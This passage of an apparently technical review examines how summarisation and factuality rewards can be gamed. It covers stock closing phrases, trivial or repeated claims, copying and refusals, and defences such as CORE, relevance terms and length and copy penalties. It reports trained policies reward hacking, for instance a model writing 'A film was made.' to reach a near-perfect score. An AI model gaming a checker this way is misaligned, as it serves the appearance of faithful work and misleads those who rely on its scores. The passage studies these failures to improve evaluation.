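MiniCheck gave the claim about water a score near 0, which indicates that the document doesn't support it. The fragment "The document discusses" scored 0.98 alone, and the claim followed by the fragment scored 0.49, as it would if MiniCheck averaged the two scores. The UniEval example fits the same pattern. In these two cases the phrase probably didn't change the checker's score for the original claim, and a developer who looked at each sentence separately would still see the problem. The SummaC-Conv and AlignScore examples scored well above the average, so either those metrics combine their scores differently or the phrase raised the score of the claim next to it.

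"The document discusses" is not a complete claim, so it wastes the reader's time but can't make a summary less faithful. The longer sentence is a claim that the summary is accurate. If the summary is unfaithful, that claim is false, and a checker that accepts it has missed an error.

For comparison, Ramprasad and Wallace measured how much scores improve when large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini write the summaries instead of smaller ones such as Llama-7B and BART. Adding the fixed phrases often raised scores more than switching to a larger model, especially under the NLI metric and the specialised metrics. On a leaderboard that used one of these metrics, a weak summariser could outrank a much better one by adding a stock closing sentence. Anyone who read a few of its summaries would notice, but when scoring is automatic, it's possible that nobody reads them.

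One could object that nobody designed these checkers for sentence fragments or for summaries that include claims of their own accuracy, so odd scores are to be expected. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary, so it is unclear which inputs should count as normal. Their reply is stronger for training than for evaluation, because a policy in training moves towards whatever text gets a high score, however odd. Ordinary summarisers rarely write such phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how well a metric compares two of them.

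Still, researchers wrote these texts, and the experiment doesn't show that a policy would discover them. Suppose the starting model would end a summary with the self-endorsing sentence once in a billion times. A training run that samples a few million summaries would almost certainly never produce it, so the reward couldn't reinforce it. Even a policy that found it would incur a KL penalty. Under the formula that Roit and colleagues used, with α at 0.1, the penalty for always adding the sentence would be 0.1 × log(10⁹), or about 2.1. Raising the score from 0.33 to 0.76, as in the AlignScore example, would add only 0.75 to the reward, but raising it from 0.005 to 0.49 would add 4.1, which is more than the penalty.

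More natural filler is much easier for a model to learn. If the starting model writes "The article discusses a footbridge" once in 10,000 summaries, the training run will sample it hundreds of times, and always including it carries a penalty of about 0.9. Pham and colleagues found that policies rewarded for the share of supported sentences did write empty sentences.

### When the judge already knows the answer

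ChatGPT-DA was the most robust of the six metrics, but Ramprasad and Wallace suspected that GPT-4o-mini might be judging claims by facts it had learned in training instead of by the article. Ordinary articles can't be used to test this, because they usually agree with those facts. So they used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs each true claim from Wikipedia with a false version and an article altered to support that version.

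If someone edits an article to put the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, a summary that places it in Lyon is faithful to the article, while one that places it in Paris is true but unfaithful. A judge that relies only on the source should prefer the Lyon summary for the edited article as clearly as it prefers the Paris summary for the original.

GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with genuine articles and about 3% with altered ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also narrower with altered articles, by more than chance could explain. So the model's own knowledge influences its scores, but rarely enough to make it score the unsupported summary higher.

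The 3% figure may understate the problem for summarisation. In this test, the article directly contradicts the unsupported summary, so a careful judge can check the summary against a specific sentence. A summariser more often adds a true detail that the article never mentions, like the ambassador's title that the entailment reward accepted. The judge then has to detect that the detail is missing from the article, even though its training suggests the detail is correct. On the other hand, few real articles contradict well-known facts as openly as these altered ones do. Ramprasad and Wallace expect the weakness to matter most for fiction, disputed topics and facts that have changed since the model's training.

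### Padding a claim-by-claim score

Language-model judges that check a text one claim at a time can also give high scores to text with almost no content. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *CORE* with FActScore, which reports the share of a text's claims that a knowledge source supports. An ordinary machine-written biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%. When the researchers instead asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, the result scored 100% by saying that he is a professional player, is part of a squad, and plays in a league.

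The judge isn't making a mistake here, since all of these claims are true and the source supports them. The score goes up because of how FActScore counts. If a text has $n$ claims with precision $p$, and a model adds $m$ claims with precision $q$, the new precision is

$$\frac{np+mq}{n+m}.$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $q$ is higher than $p$. The added claims can be true of anyone ("Adil Rami exists") or can repeat the one fact the model is most confident in. One of the repetitive samples in the paper's appendix contains about twenty rewordings of the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian.

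Jiang and colleagues trained models to write both kinds of text. They wrote a few examples by hand and used Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to generate more in the same style. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. They also used Mistral as the judge. The right-hand column of the table gives the scores after their correction, CORE.

| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with CORE (%) |
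|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 contains little information about most of these people, yet its trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real ones. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, presumably because repeating a fact only helps if the fact is correct.

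They also used padding to hide errors. They extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false, and merged the claims back into continuous text. FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. Then they appended sentences from the model that writes trivial claims. Six sentences brought the score back to 54.2%, and ten raised it to 57.0%, higher than the score of the original biographies. Ten repetitive sentences raised it to 56.2%.

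The six-point fall to 47.7% looks small for a text with half of its true claims falsified, since a reader would learn about half as many true things from it as before. The fall was probably small because the ordinary biographies already contained many unsupported claims, while the damaged versions started from only the supported ones.

The formula also implies that padding helps an inaccurate model more than an accurate one, and the paper's results for other subjects fit this. On medical questions, with a metric that checks claims by web search, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% and its trivial ones 83.6%, so mixing the two would barely change the score. Padding of that quality would lower the score of a summariser with 95% of its claims supported. To raise its score, that summariser would need filler that the checker accepts more than 95% of the time.

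All of this padded text came from models that had learned to imitate examples of padding. Jiang and colleagues didn't reward any model for its FActScore. Their results show how much a policy could raise its score by padding, and that even GPT-2 can produce padding, but they don't show that training on the score would lead to it.

### Counting only informative, distinct claims

CORE works between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them, and decides which claims should count. It first gives each claim a weight according to how surprising the claim is. For this it uses a short list of "bleached" claims that hold for nearly any subject, such as "X is a person", "X exists" and "X breathes". A model estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ that a claim $c$ is true given a bleached claim $h$, and the weight is

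$$w(c)=\min_{h}\,\bigl(-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr).$$

A claim that follows from any of the bleached ones has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. A claim that gives a specific date has a low probability and so a high weight. Among sets in which no claim entails another, CORE then picks the one with the largest total weight. It also requires that enough of the chosen claims follow from the sentences they were extracted from, because extraction can introduce errors.

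Suppose a padded summary of the footbridge notice gives the four claims below, with invented probabilities.

| Claim | Supported by the notice? | Probability from bleached claims | Weight | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the footbridge on 3 March | Yes | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes |
| The council will close the footbridge | Yes | 0.02 | 3.9 | No |
| There is a footbridge | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | No |
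| The bridge opened in 1931 | No | 0.005 | 5.3 | Yes |

Ordinary factual precision is 3/4. The first claim entails the second and third, so CORE can keep only one of the three and keeps the one with the largest weight. Precision falls to 1/2. Without the weights, CORE could equally have kept "There is a footbridge". CORE also subtracts a small amount from every weight, so that a trivial claim's weight falls below zero and the claim is dropped even when no other claim entails it.

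The weights also stop a model from raising its score by listing every possible answer. If a text claims that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the claims must be right, and it counts towards ordinary precision. The combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails, has a probability close to zero and so has a very large weight. CORE keeps the combined claim instead of the two separate ones, so the text scores zero.

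In the padding experiment, CORE lowered the score of the ordinary biographies only slightly, from 54.0% to 49.6%. The damaged biographies scored 41.0% with CORE, and adding ten trivial sentences raised that to 42.2%. Repetitive sentences never raised it above 43.1%. Replacing the entailment model inside CORE with two others barely changed the scores.

Even with CORE, Mistral's trivial texts about places still scored 53.7%, compared with 78.3% for its ordinary ones. CORE also lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may have contained that much filler, or CORE may have discarded claims that a patient would want to know. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human judgements that could show which, because they think reliable human labels for factual precision are hard to obtain. They also warn that CORE may not stop all text written to inflate the score.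 For example, a policy trained to maximise its CORE score might learn to produce claims that the weighting model rates as surprising but that are easy to get right.

CORE also selects only from the claims in a text, so it cannot penalise omissions. A biography that consists of one correct, informative claim still scores 100%.

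## Rewarding precision in long answers, and paying for detail as well

A developer can discourage omission by rewarding a model for making more supported claims as well as for precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), but their model then filled its answers with facts that had little to do with the question, so they added a third reward term for relevance.

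The models in this experiment answer questions such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" from memory instead of summarising a source, and a checker looks for evidence on the web. The score therefore measures whether claims are true, as far as search results show, and an answer can use any fact in the world. A summariser that drifts off the point can use only marginal facts from its source, because anything from elsewhere counts as unsupported. Both kinds of model get more reward for making safer claims, but the effects may differ in size because a summariser has far fewer safe but irrelevant facts to use. A developer who has the source can also list what a good summary should contain, which is hard to do for an open question.

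### A reward with three terms

The checker is VeriScore, which extracts the verifiable claims from an answer, runs a Google search for each and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Let $T$ be the number of claims and $F$ the number supported. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other answer $y$ gets

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

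The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, at a rate that falls as the answer gets longer. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one the original model wrote for the same question.

The detail term discourages short answers, but it doesn't require the extra facts to be relevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. These facts are more substantial than the trivial claims that inflate FActScore, but they are equally useless to someone who asked about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article.

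Three hypothetical answers to that question show how much the weights matter. The first is relevant and detailed, with 30 of its 40 claims supported. The second makes five claims about Wildes, all supported. The third is mostly about immigration law, with 57 of its 60 claims supported. The judge rates only the first as better than the original model's answer.

| Answer | Precision only | Detail, λ = 0.01 | Relevance, μ = 0.1 | Both at 0.1 |
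|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and relevant | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Brief | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Mostly off the subject | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.34 |

The answer about immigration law wins in every column. At this weight, the judge's preference is worth ten points of precision, so it can't make up for a gap of twenty. Relevance can affect which answer wins only when the competing answers are fairly close in precision, as may usually be the case when one model samples them for the same question.

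Because of the added 1 in the denominator, an answer with one supported claim and no errors scores 0.5, one with nine scores 0.9, and one with 49 scores 0.98. The "precision" term therefore already rewards adding the first few claims, so training on it does not push a model to shrink its answers to a single fact.

### How the models learned

Chen and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They had a larger Llama model write 7,000 factual questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings work. The small model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 of these questions, with a passage of reasoning before every answer. They scored the answers with VeriScore and fine-tuned the small model on the most precise answer to each question.

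Chen and colleagues used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling four answers per question. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this, so they processed the claims in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The relevance judge was the original 8-billion-parameter model, which wrote its own answer to each question and compared it with the sampled answer to pick the better one.

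They used the same 4,000 questions to train a comparison model with DPO. Each training pair contained two answers that differed greatly in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length limit the model could have learned to prefer brevity.

The final evaluation on six benchmarks used the original VeriScore instead, which extracts and checks claims with different models. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were more helpful than the original model's. The evaluation is therefore partly held out from training, but it follows the same steps as the reward, so errors from the method or the search results would affect both.

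### What each term changed

The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. All the GRPO models started from the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned on precise answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | not given | 51.0 |
| DPO on precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | not given | 37.8 |
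| GRPO: precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| GRPO: precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| GRPO: precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| GRPO: all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| GRPO: all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers raised precision by 11 points, but also led it to omit a quarter of the supported claims.

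Reinforcement learning on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 17.5 to 30.0, well above the original model's 23.5, and cut unsupported claims by more than half. Chen and colleagues write that optimising only for factuality led to much shorter and less detailed answers, but their table doesn't show that for this model. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped a little. The fine-tuned model had also become terse, so it may have been leaving out many facts it could have stated correctly.

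Under precision alone, the failure appears in the last column, where GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term lowered the trained model's preference rate further, from 43.5% to 36.9%, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and attribute the drop to general statements that are correct but less relevant, which would raise both scores.

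The detail term alone seems unlikely to have caused so large a change. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.0024 to the reward, roughly the same as raising precision by a quarter of a percentage point. A bonus that small would rarely change which of four answers score above average. The table gives one result per setting and no margins of error, so some of the difference between these two models may be due to chance.

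The relevance term had a larger and more plausible effect. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding it raised the preference rate by 10.9 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Its detail weight is zero, so the 23% increase in supported claims they report over the original model came without an explicit reward for detail.

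With all three terms and the small detail weight, the model made a few more supported claims and its preference rate stayed just above 50%. With the larger weight, it made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its preference rate again fell below 50%. The relevance term only partly offsets the incentive to add marginal facts, so a developer has to find weights that balance the two.

Most of the main model's advantage over DPO also comes from the reward. Its preference rate is 16.6 points higher, but the DPO pairs did not reflect relevance. GRPO with precision alone, the fairer comparison, is only 5.7 points ahead of DPO. Matching the lengths of the DPO pairs seems to have prevented short answers without making the answers more helpful.

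### A judge that may like invented details

Chen and colleagues treat a low preference rate as a sign that answers are less relevant. But GPT-4o didn't check the claims against the web, so it may also have preferred answers with specific details that were false.

Their tests of existing reasoning models give some reason to suspect this. On the hardest prompts in the Factory benchmark, 13.9% of the reasoning model QwQ 32B's claims were supported, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without long reasoning. The two made almost the same number of supported claims per answer. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time.

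The DPO model had the reverse result on the same prompts. It was more than twice as precise as the original Llama model (50.9% against 22.2%) and made twice as many supported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred it in only 30.1% of comparisons. Its answers may have been badly off topic, or they may have looked thin next to answers full of confidently stated inventions. To find out, someone would have to read the answers for relevance and accuracy separately, and Chen and colleagues had no human raters because of the cost.

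If the judge does favour answers with invented details, rewarding its approval could bring those details back. The main model shows little sign of this, presumably because the precision term kept them out. Its answers contain only 0.7 more unsupported claims than those of the model trained on precision alone. The policy also doesn't seem to have learned tricks that work only on the relevance judge used in training, since GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had a preference rate that rose along with that judge's approval.

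The paper prints one pair of answers in full, on the Bellevue Hospital Center. The original model's answer includes an invented founder and an invented annual number of emergency visits. The trained model's answer leaves both out and adds the hospital's address, but it gives the address twice, repeats that the hospital opened in 1736 to care for the poor, and ends by calling it an important institution. One example can't show how common such repetition is, but rewarding precision and the number of supported claims wouldn't discourage it unless the checker removes duplicates.

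### Benchmarks that check whether the answer is useful

Benchmarks that rank models by support alone have the same problem, so FACTS Grounding disqualifies responses that don't address the request.

Jacovi and colleagues published scores from before and after disqualification. The overall averages fell by as little as 0.4 points, for OpenAI's o1-preview, and as much as 2.9 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dropped from first place to second.

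| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

The models with the highest scores lost the most, even in proportion to their scores. A small part of their lead may therefore have come from responses that were safe because they said little. But they kept most of their lead, and the new leader is ahead by less than the margin of error.

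The filter may be too weak to show the full effect. Jacovi and colleagues tested the three judges on 450 responses with human labels. With the instructions they chose, the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the responses that people had labelled ineligible. (The table doesn't show which class is which, but under the opposite reading, the judges would have disqualified most good responses and scores would have fallen much further.) The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges agree, so it can catch at most what the most lenient judge catches, which was about 19% of the ineligible responses in that test. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

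*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the current version, which keeps the filter. The judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly revised instructions. The paper reports only final scores, so the filter's effect on newer models is unclear. At publication in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%.

The new judges still often misjudge whether a response is grounded. On 320 responses with human labels, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about a third. GPT-5 also rejected 27% of the grounded ones. A model could exploit both kinds of error by writing plain, cautious answers that a strict judge won't reject and a lenient filter won't disqualify.

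The leaderboard has a stronger safeguard for questions about images. People wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and a response counts only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of responses free of contradictions, at 65.1%, but it came fifth once coverage counted as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, though only 58.8% of its responses were free of contradictions. Scoring against such a list directly penalises omission, but someone has to write one for every question.

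Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard that covers only summaries. Its checker scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusing to summarise an article doesn't count against a model's rate.

A model could get a hallucination rate near zero by copying a passage from each article or by writing one safe sentence about it. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length and answer rate, so readers could spot one-sentence summaries and frequent refusals, but they couldn't detect copying from either figure. They also have to combine the three figures themselves, because the hallucination rate isn't adjusted for the other two.

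Counting missing summaries as failures can change a model's score a lot. In an August 2025 copy of the older leaderboard, held by Ecosyste.ms, Kimi K2 has a hallucination rate of 1.1%, close to the best models. But its answer rate is 89.5%, while every model above it has an answer rate of at least 99.7%. If every missing summary counted as a failure, Kimi K2's failure rate would be about 11.5%. The leading model, from AntGroup, has a hallucination rate of 0.6% and writes 87 words on average, more than any of the next five, so short summaries don't explain the top of the table.

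### Summaries that have to answer questions

Relevance is easier to define when a summary has a known use. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser that reads a scientific paper in 500-token pieces and, after each piece, rewrites its summary in at most 500 tokens. At the end, another model answers multiple-choice questions about the paper using only the summary. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a third of a point, and "insufficient information" scores zero.

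This task score arrives only after the last piece, so it tells the summariser little about what it should have kept from the third. Jeong and colleagues add two rewards at every step. Both come from a critic, a language model $q$ that estimates how probable a text is. With $z$ for the new summary, $h$ for the previous summary and the new piece of the paper, and $Y$ for the correct answers, the rewards are

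$$r_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{q(Y\mid z)}{q(Y)},\qquad r_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z\mid h)}{q(z)},$$

where $|Y|$ and $|z|$ are lengths in tokens. The first is high when the summary makes the correct answers easier to predict, so it pays for useful content. The second is high when the text that the summariser has just read makes the summary more probable, so it pays for grounding. Scoring every token of the summary matters here. A test of how well the summary lets the critic reconstruct the source might not penalise a false sentence placed beside true ones.

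The two rewards are then limited and combined:

$$\hat r=w_s\left(\sigma(\alpha_s(r_{\text{pred}}-b_s))-\tfrac12\right)+w_c\left(\sigma(\alpha_c(r_{\text{cons}}-b_c))-\tfrac12\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a summariser can't keep earning more by pushing one of the two rewards ever higher. The constants $b_s$ and $b_c$ give a typical summary from the untrained model a reward of about zero, and $w_c$ is smaller than $w_s$ so that grounding doesn't outweigh content. Training starts with both the task score and $\hat r$, and $\hat r$ fades to zero about halfway through.

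Jeong and colleagues argue that rewarding content alone would lead to fabrication, because a summariser could write plausible text that helps predict the answers without having found it in the paper. They tested this by training versions without some of the reward terms. GPT-4.1 checked each claim in the final summaries against the paper and compared the usefulness of each method's summaries with that of the untrained model's. MemAgent, an earlier method, trains on the task score alone.

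| Reward | Supported claims | Claims supported (%) | Claims contradicted (%) | Preferred for usefulness (%) | Question score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.0 | 98.0 | 0.5 | – | 31.3 |
| MemAgent | 47.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 80.1 | 52.9 |
| Task score only | 47.3 | 98.4 | 0.7 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
| Task score and content | 49.9 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 74.4 | 51.5 |
| Content and grounding | 63.4 | 98.1 | 0.8 | 47.0 | 50.3 |
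| All three (MaxIM) | 54.0 | 97.5 | 1.1 | 72.9 | 66.4 |

The fabrication didn't happen on scientific papers, where the version without the grounding reward was slightly better supported than full MaxIM and had about half its rate of contradictions. The differences are small, and MaxIM's summaries include more information. Based on the averages, MaxIM makes about 21 more supported claims than the untrained model and less than one more unsupported claim, a tradeoff most readers would accept.

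The summariser trained on content and grounding without the task score showed the same pattern that Chen and colleagues saw with their detail term. Its summaries contained the most supported claims of any model's, nearly twice as many as the untrained model's, but GPT-4.1 rated them slightly less useful. Here all the extra facts came from the paper being summarised, so a single long source evidently contains enough marginal material to cause the same problem in summaries.

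Full MaxIM has by far the best question score, but this measure is the closest to its training. The test used new papers but the same kind of questions. On usefulness, MaxIM scored lower than MemAgent (72.9% to 80.1%) when GPT-4.1 compared each with the untrained model near the end of reading. When GPT-4.1 compared the two directly, it preferred MaxIM at every stage. These conflicting results come from a single judge, so they don't show which summaries a person would rather read.

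Keeping the two step-by-step rewards until the end of training lowered the question score from 66.4% to 57.1%. They apparently help the policy find good summaries early on, but they eventually pull it away from what the task needs. The grounding reward might also encourage copying. The critic assigns a distinctive source phrase a much higher probability when it is given the source than when it isn't, so quoting the phrase should score well. The main results don't include a measure of copying, so they can't show whether this happened.

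In a second task, the summariser kept notes on a user's goals and preferences during a conversation, and an assistant relied on those notes. The grounding reward seems to have mattered more in this task. Without it, 6.5% of the claims in the notes contradicted the conversation, compared with 4.3% for full MaxIM. Notes about someone's intentions require guesswork, so they leave more room for invention than notes on a paper.

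This task also showed that notes can score well without helping the assistant. The task score rated the accuracy of the final notes from 1 to 10. Training on it alone produced notes rated 8.79, close to MaxIM's 9.00, but GPT-4.1 rated users' satisfaction 0.30 points lower with those notes than with none. Jeong and colleagues explain that the final rating can be high despite errors and omissions during the conversation, when the assistant is already acting on them. Even MaxIM's notes raised satisfaction by an average of only 0.05 points compared with having none.

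### Matching topics without checking claims

In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) based the reward mainly on the summary's content and did not check whether the sources supported it. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise several news articles or research abstracts at once. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the main topics of each source document and of the summary in words or short phrases.

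The reward compares the two lists by meaning. Coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and the closest summary topic. Topic precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and the closest source topic. The topic score is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over all the source documents. A summary therefore scores poorly if it omits one of the documents or covers subjects that none of them discuss.

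In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length. Li and colleagues added a second reward, which is 1 at the target length $L$ and falls as the summary's length $\ell$ moves away from it in either direction:

$$R_{\text{len}}=\exp\left(-\frac{|L-\ell|}{L}\right).$$

A length target rules out very short and very long summaries, so it prevents the crudest kind of omission. However, a developer has to choose the target in advance, and a summary of the right length can still consist of padding.

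On the news dataset, the topic reward raised coverage from 0.513 to 0.540 and topic precision from 0.622 to 0.676. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 79 of 100 comparisons, and in 69 of 100 when the order of presentation was reversed. Training seems to have improved more than the reward score, though some of the preference may be due to the summaries being a better length.

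Li and colleagues knew that a model might earn this reward by repeating topic words without writing a coherent summary. Two of them read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no excessive repetition, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%. They suggest that the length reward helped, because a model that loops on one word would exceed the target length.

They did not use an entailment metric because, in a preliminary test, SummaC sometimes gave human-written reference summaries lower scores than summaries a model wrote from a simple prompt. Some of the model's summaries closely followed the first paragraph of the source, which gave their sentences very high entailment scores.

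But the topic reward cannot detect a false claim about the right topic. "The council has reopened the Mill Lane footbridge after repairing two rusted supports" shares nearly all its topics with the closure notice but contradicts it. The inspection of 200 summaries looked for repeated words, so it doesn't show how often the trained model made such errors.

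## Training on the share of supported sentences, and what each defence changed

Li and colleagues rewarded content without checking whether it was supported. Pham and colleagues instead rewarded support alone, then added the usual defences to that reward. Each defence blocked one easy way of raising the score, and the model switched to another.

Their models receive a question and one to five retrieved passages, and write an answer from them. This is close to summarising the passages for someone who wants to know one thing, with two relevant differences. The model can restate the question, which makes empty sentences easy to write. The passages may also lack the answer, in which case the model should say so, whereas an ordinary summariser never needs to refuse because every article can be summarised. The prompt told the models to answer in their own words, to use only the passages, and to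 say if the passages didn't contain the answer, but the reward enforced only the second instruction.

### Why copying raises the reward

The reward $R$ is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker marks as supported. Pham and colleagues classify a sentence as copied or authored by how many of its words fall in runs of at least five words that also occur in the passages, with the threshold at half of the sentence's words.

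Take an answer with $n$ sentences and let $\rho$ be the share that are copied. If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and $s_a$ the share of authored ones, then

$$R=\frac{\rho n\,s_c+(1-\rho)n\,s_a}{n}=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

As long as copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, $R$ rises in a straight line with the share of copying.

Human labels from RAGTruth give an idea of the slope. Across 131,087 annotated sentences, 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones contained an error, so $s_a$ is 0.878 and $s_c$ is 0.981. A model that copies a fifth of its sentences scores 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103, or 0.899, and one that copies four fifths scores 0.960. The extra copying removes more than half of the measured errors without making the sentences the model writes itself any more reliable.

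The older checkers that Durmus and colleagues tested overrated copied text, but that isn't the main problem here, because people also found copied sentences unsupported much less often. The reward's checker, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, marked authored sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. In RAGTruth, the ratio from human labels is 6.4, though for answers by other models. It is correct to reward copied sentences as faithful, but a higher reward doesn't show whether the model has become better at writing faithful sentences itself.

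This preference affects selection as well as training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from untrained models and took the one with the highest reward, copying increased for every model and dataset.

### Fourteen-word answers

They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. Exact match in the table is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's text. The empty sentences column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are empty. They used both penalties with GRPO, adding the copy penalty on top of the KL penalty.

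| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| Copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
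| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Without a penalty, the reward rose almost to its maximum. The copy share nearly doubled, and 81% of the answers no longer contained any authored sentences.

Copying can't account for the whole rise. In samples from the untrained model, the checker rejected 4.2% of copied sentences on ASQA, so a model that copied every sentence would score about 95.8 if the rejection rate stayed the same. To reach 98.9, the policy also had to avoid the sentences most likely to fail, and a one-sentence answer contains few chances for failure. The short answers still kept about 60% of the original exact-match score with less than a fifth of the words. A reader who wanted one date might prefer them, but they would offer very little to someone who wanted an explanation.

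Llama-3.1-8B responded differently to the same reward. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank to fewer than eight words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5.

This result fills a gap in the evidence on empty text, because the policy learned to pad from the reward alone. Ramprasad and Wallace wrote their padding by hand, and Jiang and colleagues trained models to imitate padding. However, the training had no KL penalty to restrain the policy, and this was a single run, so another run might have ended in copying.

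### Each penalty and its side effect

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, answers became a fifth shorter, and the share of empty sentences rose by seven percentage points. The untrained model already refused 6.1% of the questions, so the penalty probably did little to discourage refusals. Pham and colleagues used one standard penalty weight throughout. They argue that a heavier one would only have shrunk the gain in reward along with the side effects, but they didn't train a model to test this.

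Part of the rise in refusals, which the table records as a failure, may be the models becoming more careful rather than cheating. The researchers had Gemma-4-31B, a Google model not used in training, decide whether the passages answered each question that a model had refused. For the four models trained with the KL penalty, it judged that the passages lacked the answer in 79.0% of cases, so many of the new refusals may have been correct.

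The copy penalty, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the answer's copy share from the reward, did much more damage. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c-s_a$ so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward than an authored one. The gap was only 0.071 for this model, yet the model ended up refusing 64.5% of the questions.

The way GRPO scales rewards may explain why such a light penalty had so large an effect. Suppose all eight answers to a question are fully supported. Seven have a copy share of 0.4, and the eighth is a refusal that copies nothing. Without the penalty, all eight score 1, so GRPO makes no change. The penalty lowers the seven to 0.972 and leaves the refusal at 1. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation, so the refusal gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if the other seven had scored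 0.

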